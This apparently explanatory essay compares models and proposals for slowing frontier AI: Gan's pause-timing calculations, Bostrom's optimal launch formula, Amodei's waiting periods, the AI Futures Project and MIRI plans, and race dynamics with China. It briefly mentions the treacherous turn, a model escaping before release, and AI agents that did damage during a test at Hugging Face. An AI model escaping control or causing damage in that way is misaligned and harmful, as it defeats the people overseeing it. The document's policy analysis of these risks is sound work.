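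Yet Gan's own calculations usually favour an early pause. He assumes that safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later AI model, so a month of it at the start reduces all the danger ahead. He starts from the AI Futures Project's guess of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start, with the research compute moved to safety, cuts this to 15%. Pausing very late makes things worse, because the company is then running a dangerous model and few later models remain to benefit from what it learns. If safety research gets only its usual 5% of research compute during the pause, pausing after about month 16 raises the total risk.

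Gan also considers a case where safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the climb and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then. The best time to pause moves to just after month nine, although waiting until then only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%. A late pause also does better if the danger continues after the climb, whereas the main model assumes it ends.

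Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly danger below a limit and to delay AI by no more than a year. That delay would give the regulator 30 months in total. The final model needs enough safety knowledge to cut its danger 57-fold, which takes at least 17.2 months if all compute goes to safety research. So if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule.

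One policy that keeps them is to do only safety research for a year and then advance at the original pace. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company needs only an eighth of it to keep that pace and can use the rest for safety. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive.

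These percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Gan assumes that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. He gets this figure by supposing that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, as the AI Futures Project thinks strict regulation could. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute would raise the risk by about five percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous models.

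### Waiting costs lives too

Gan leaves out the people who would die while superintelligence is delayed, but Nick Bostrom, who described the treacherous turn, counts them. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, people would live longer on average if superintelligence were launched immediately than if it were never built, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

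But people can also launch later, when it is safer. If safety work reduces the danger at a steady rate, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the chance that launching today kills everyone, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the danger falls. If safety work removes a share g of the danger each year, r is −ln(1 − g). When the formula gives zero or less, launching at once is best.

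Under the formula, a long wait makes sense only when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If launching today carries a 50% chance of disaster and safety work removes 1% of the danger each year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the danger too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. The best wait is 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% a year, but only 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%, because the danger soon becomes small.

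Bostrom expects safety progress to be uneven. Once companies have a system ready to launch, researchers can study it directly and use it to help them, so he assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then much slower gains. He summarizes the best plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, this means pausing for months or a few years once a system is ready to launch. Sometimes it is even best to speed up development before then.

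This is nearly the opposite of Gan's main result. In Bostrom's model the disaster happens at launch, so a company can safely keep a finished system in its laboratory and study it. In Gan's, a company runs a risk every month it holds a very capable model. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports Gan on this point, because those agents did their damage during a test. Bostrom and Gan also disagree about how much researchers can learn from weaker models before the final one exists.

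The risk Bostrom finds acceptable also depends on whose lives count and how much superintelligence would lengthen them. He considers only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work, but he notes that counting future generations can make even very long delays worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never choice would fall from 97% to 33%.

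In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for caution in adopting a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be very harmful. Industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back, so society should adopt it slowly while learning how dangerous it is, and speed up if no harm appears. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because more could be lost.

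Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends on damage growing with use and on society learning about that damage before most of the economy has committed to the technology. Bostrom can recommend speed because he assumes the benefits are enormous and come only after launch. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice suits harms that come from widespread use, such as businesses depending on unreliable systems, but doesn't protect against a model that escapes before it has any customers.

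### Proposals to slow down

According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down. The letter did not ask for a slowdown itself.

In his first essay on pacing, published in September, Amodei asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, he wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments to seek coordination with other countries, including China. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed that companies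 need to pace frontier AI development.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei says Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security research during the wait. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency could also stop companies from training or using models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power, but he doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

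Anthropic has also put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Among OpenAI's leaders, Pachocki favours capability thresholds shared between companies, and Altman favours limits on superintelligence. A shared threshold has an advantage over a private one because a company that stops at it knows its competitors have to stop there too. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* had earlier proposed a related scheme, in which a developer pauses some of its work if its model fails tests for dangerous abilities, and other developers learn of the failure.

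The AI Futures Project's August proposals give the US government four options. It could pause all improvement of frontier models. It could make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. It could bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Or it could cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors, at, for example, 1% a month. The project prefers the risk cap in principle but thinks it would be the hardest to run well.

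In July the same group published an international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would delay superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes it as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with AI companies open about everything except their models' parameters. The two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. But if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the project expects, an agreement in 2029 would come too late unless something else slows AI first.

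Researchers at MIRI have gone further and drafted an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, by limiting large training runs, restricting some AI research and monitoring existing chips. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States.

| Proposal | What it restricts | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |
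| Amodei's proposed law | The same, at every frontier company | 60–90 days per model, or longer |
| AI Futures Project, model lag | Using newer models for AI research | Nine months per model |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | AI beyond top human experts, in the United States and China | 2035 to 2040 |
| MIRI researchers' agreement | Large training runs and some research, worldwide | Possibly decades |
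| Sanders and Casar bill | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development | Permanently for superintelligence; until safety rules exist for the rest |

### How much time a waiting period adds

Suppose a company would otherwise train three generations of models in a year, and that all progress stops during each wait. Waits of 14 days would add six weeks in total. Waits of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, would add a little over seven months, so the three generations would take about 19 months instead of 12.

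In the example where people finish a year late, AI crosses the threshold after two years, or six generations. Six 14-day waits would add less than three months, far short of the year needed. Six 75-day waits would add 15 months, three more than needed.

The true delay would be much shorter, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.2 times as fast. In 75 days with the old model, researchers do what would take them 68 days with the new one. The wait sets them back about a week, or three weeks over three generations. If the new model made research six times as fast, the same wait would set them back 50 days.

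The rule therefore has little effect while each model is only slightly better for research than the last, and a much larger effect when AI improves in large jumps. It also limits how often AI can improve itself. If each model has to finish its wait before it helps build the next, a 75-day rule allows fewer than five generations a year and a 14-day rule allows up to 26, even if training takes almost no time. This makes the wait more like the speed limit Amodei describes than a way to add many months to the window now.

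### Rivals at home and in China

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three companies competing for a prize that favours whoever arrives first. They finish in 18 months. If all three had to follow a rule they chose for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall from 75% to 4%. When only one company slows to that pace, the others also slow down, but by less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September, doesn't limit speed, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

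Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that this is an argument against an American pause without China, and asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

The AI Futures Project thinks an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a rival six months behind that at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the rival has fewer of these discoveries left to use as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. By this estimate, the United States could delay on its own for about a year before losing its lead, far less than MIRI's researchers want or Plan A requires.

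Some rules can also backfire. Gan finds that if the rival keeps racing, making the leader use older models for research lowers the leader's own risk but raises the world's. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the rise in capability, so the rival can catch up when its AI is already very capable. This is a reason for caution about long waiting periods, though a 14-day wait is too short to have much of this effect.

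Longer delays require an agreement, and Gan calculates that agreements get harder to keep over time. Both countries keep adding computing power during a pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster and its rival has less time to respond. After two years, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to under six. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement would be worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring cost half as much. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so it needs much cheaper monitoring or limits on new chips.

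Neither government welcomed Amodei's September essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to the newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Delays nobody outside can check

*Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for when its training run was supposed to start. The company also decides when its safety work is good enough for the run to begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but calls the delay "a pause you cannot see".

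The 14-day rule is even harder to check. It forbids work that makes models more capable and allows work that makes them safer, and Anthropic itself decides which is which. Much research does both. For example, a better method for finding a model's mistakes also helps developers correct them and sell a stronger product.

The AI Futures Project would address this problem by making companies publish the results of their required safety research, and most of the code. A company could still use that compute to improve its models' abilities, but publishing the work would help its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. Evaluators with the same access as employees could also use computer records to check whether a company had observed a waiting period. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit some evaluators with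 this access, though Mowshowitz says the companies have given less access than they promised.

### Stockpiled compute and wasted time

A pause on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips or finding better methods. In Gan's model, a company that pauses for the first 12 months and then resumes giving half its compute to capability research finishes the climb after 23 months. That is only five months later than without the pause, because the company has four times as much compute when it resumes. For the same reason, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research delays the end by only four months.

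Faster progress after a pause gives people less time to notice problems at each level of capability. But it also shortens their exposure to each dangerous system, and in Gan's model an early pause reduces the risk slightly even if researchers learn nothing from it. That result assumes the danger of moving to a stronger system depends on how much stronger it is, not on how quickly people make the move. If moving quickly is itself dangerous, the pause could increase the risk. Regulators can prevent this faster progress by limiting research compute after the pause too, as in Gan's policy of having capabilities grow at their original pace.

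The AI Futures Project warns that even during a complete halt to training, companies might generate training data in advance, and their staff would go on making models more efficient. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research while delaying pre-training of its next model.

People may also waste the time a pause gives them, and Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. Companies might spend it on paperwork that reduces no real risk, or governments might exempt military projects, which fewer people can observe. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another when they need it. The speed of safety research also depends on the form of the pause. In Gan's model, the research goes at about twice its usual speed if companies give it their idle research compute, and at half its usual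 speed if they use all their compute to serve customers, as they would under the AI Futures Project's simplest option.

Anthropic appears to be using at least some of its six weeks. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, plans to move more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those fixes make its models harder to steal but are little evidence of whether its next model will be better aligned.
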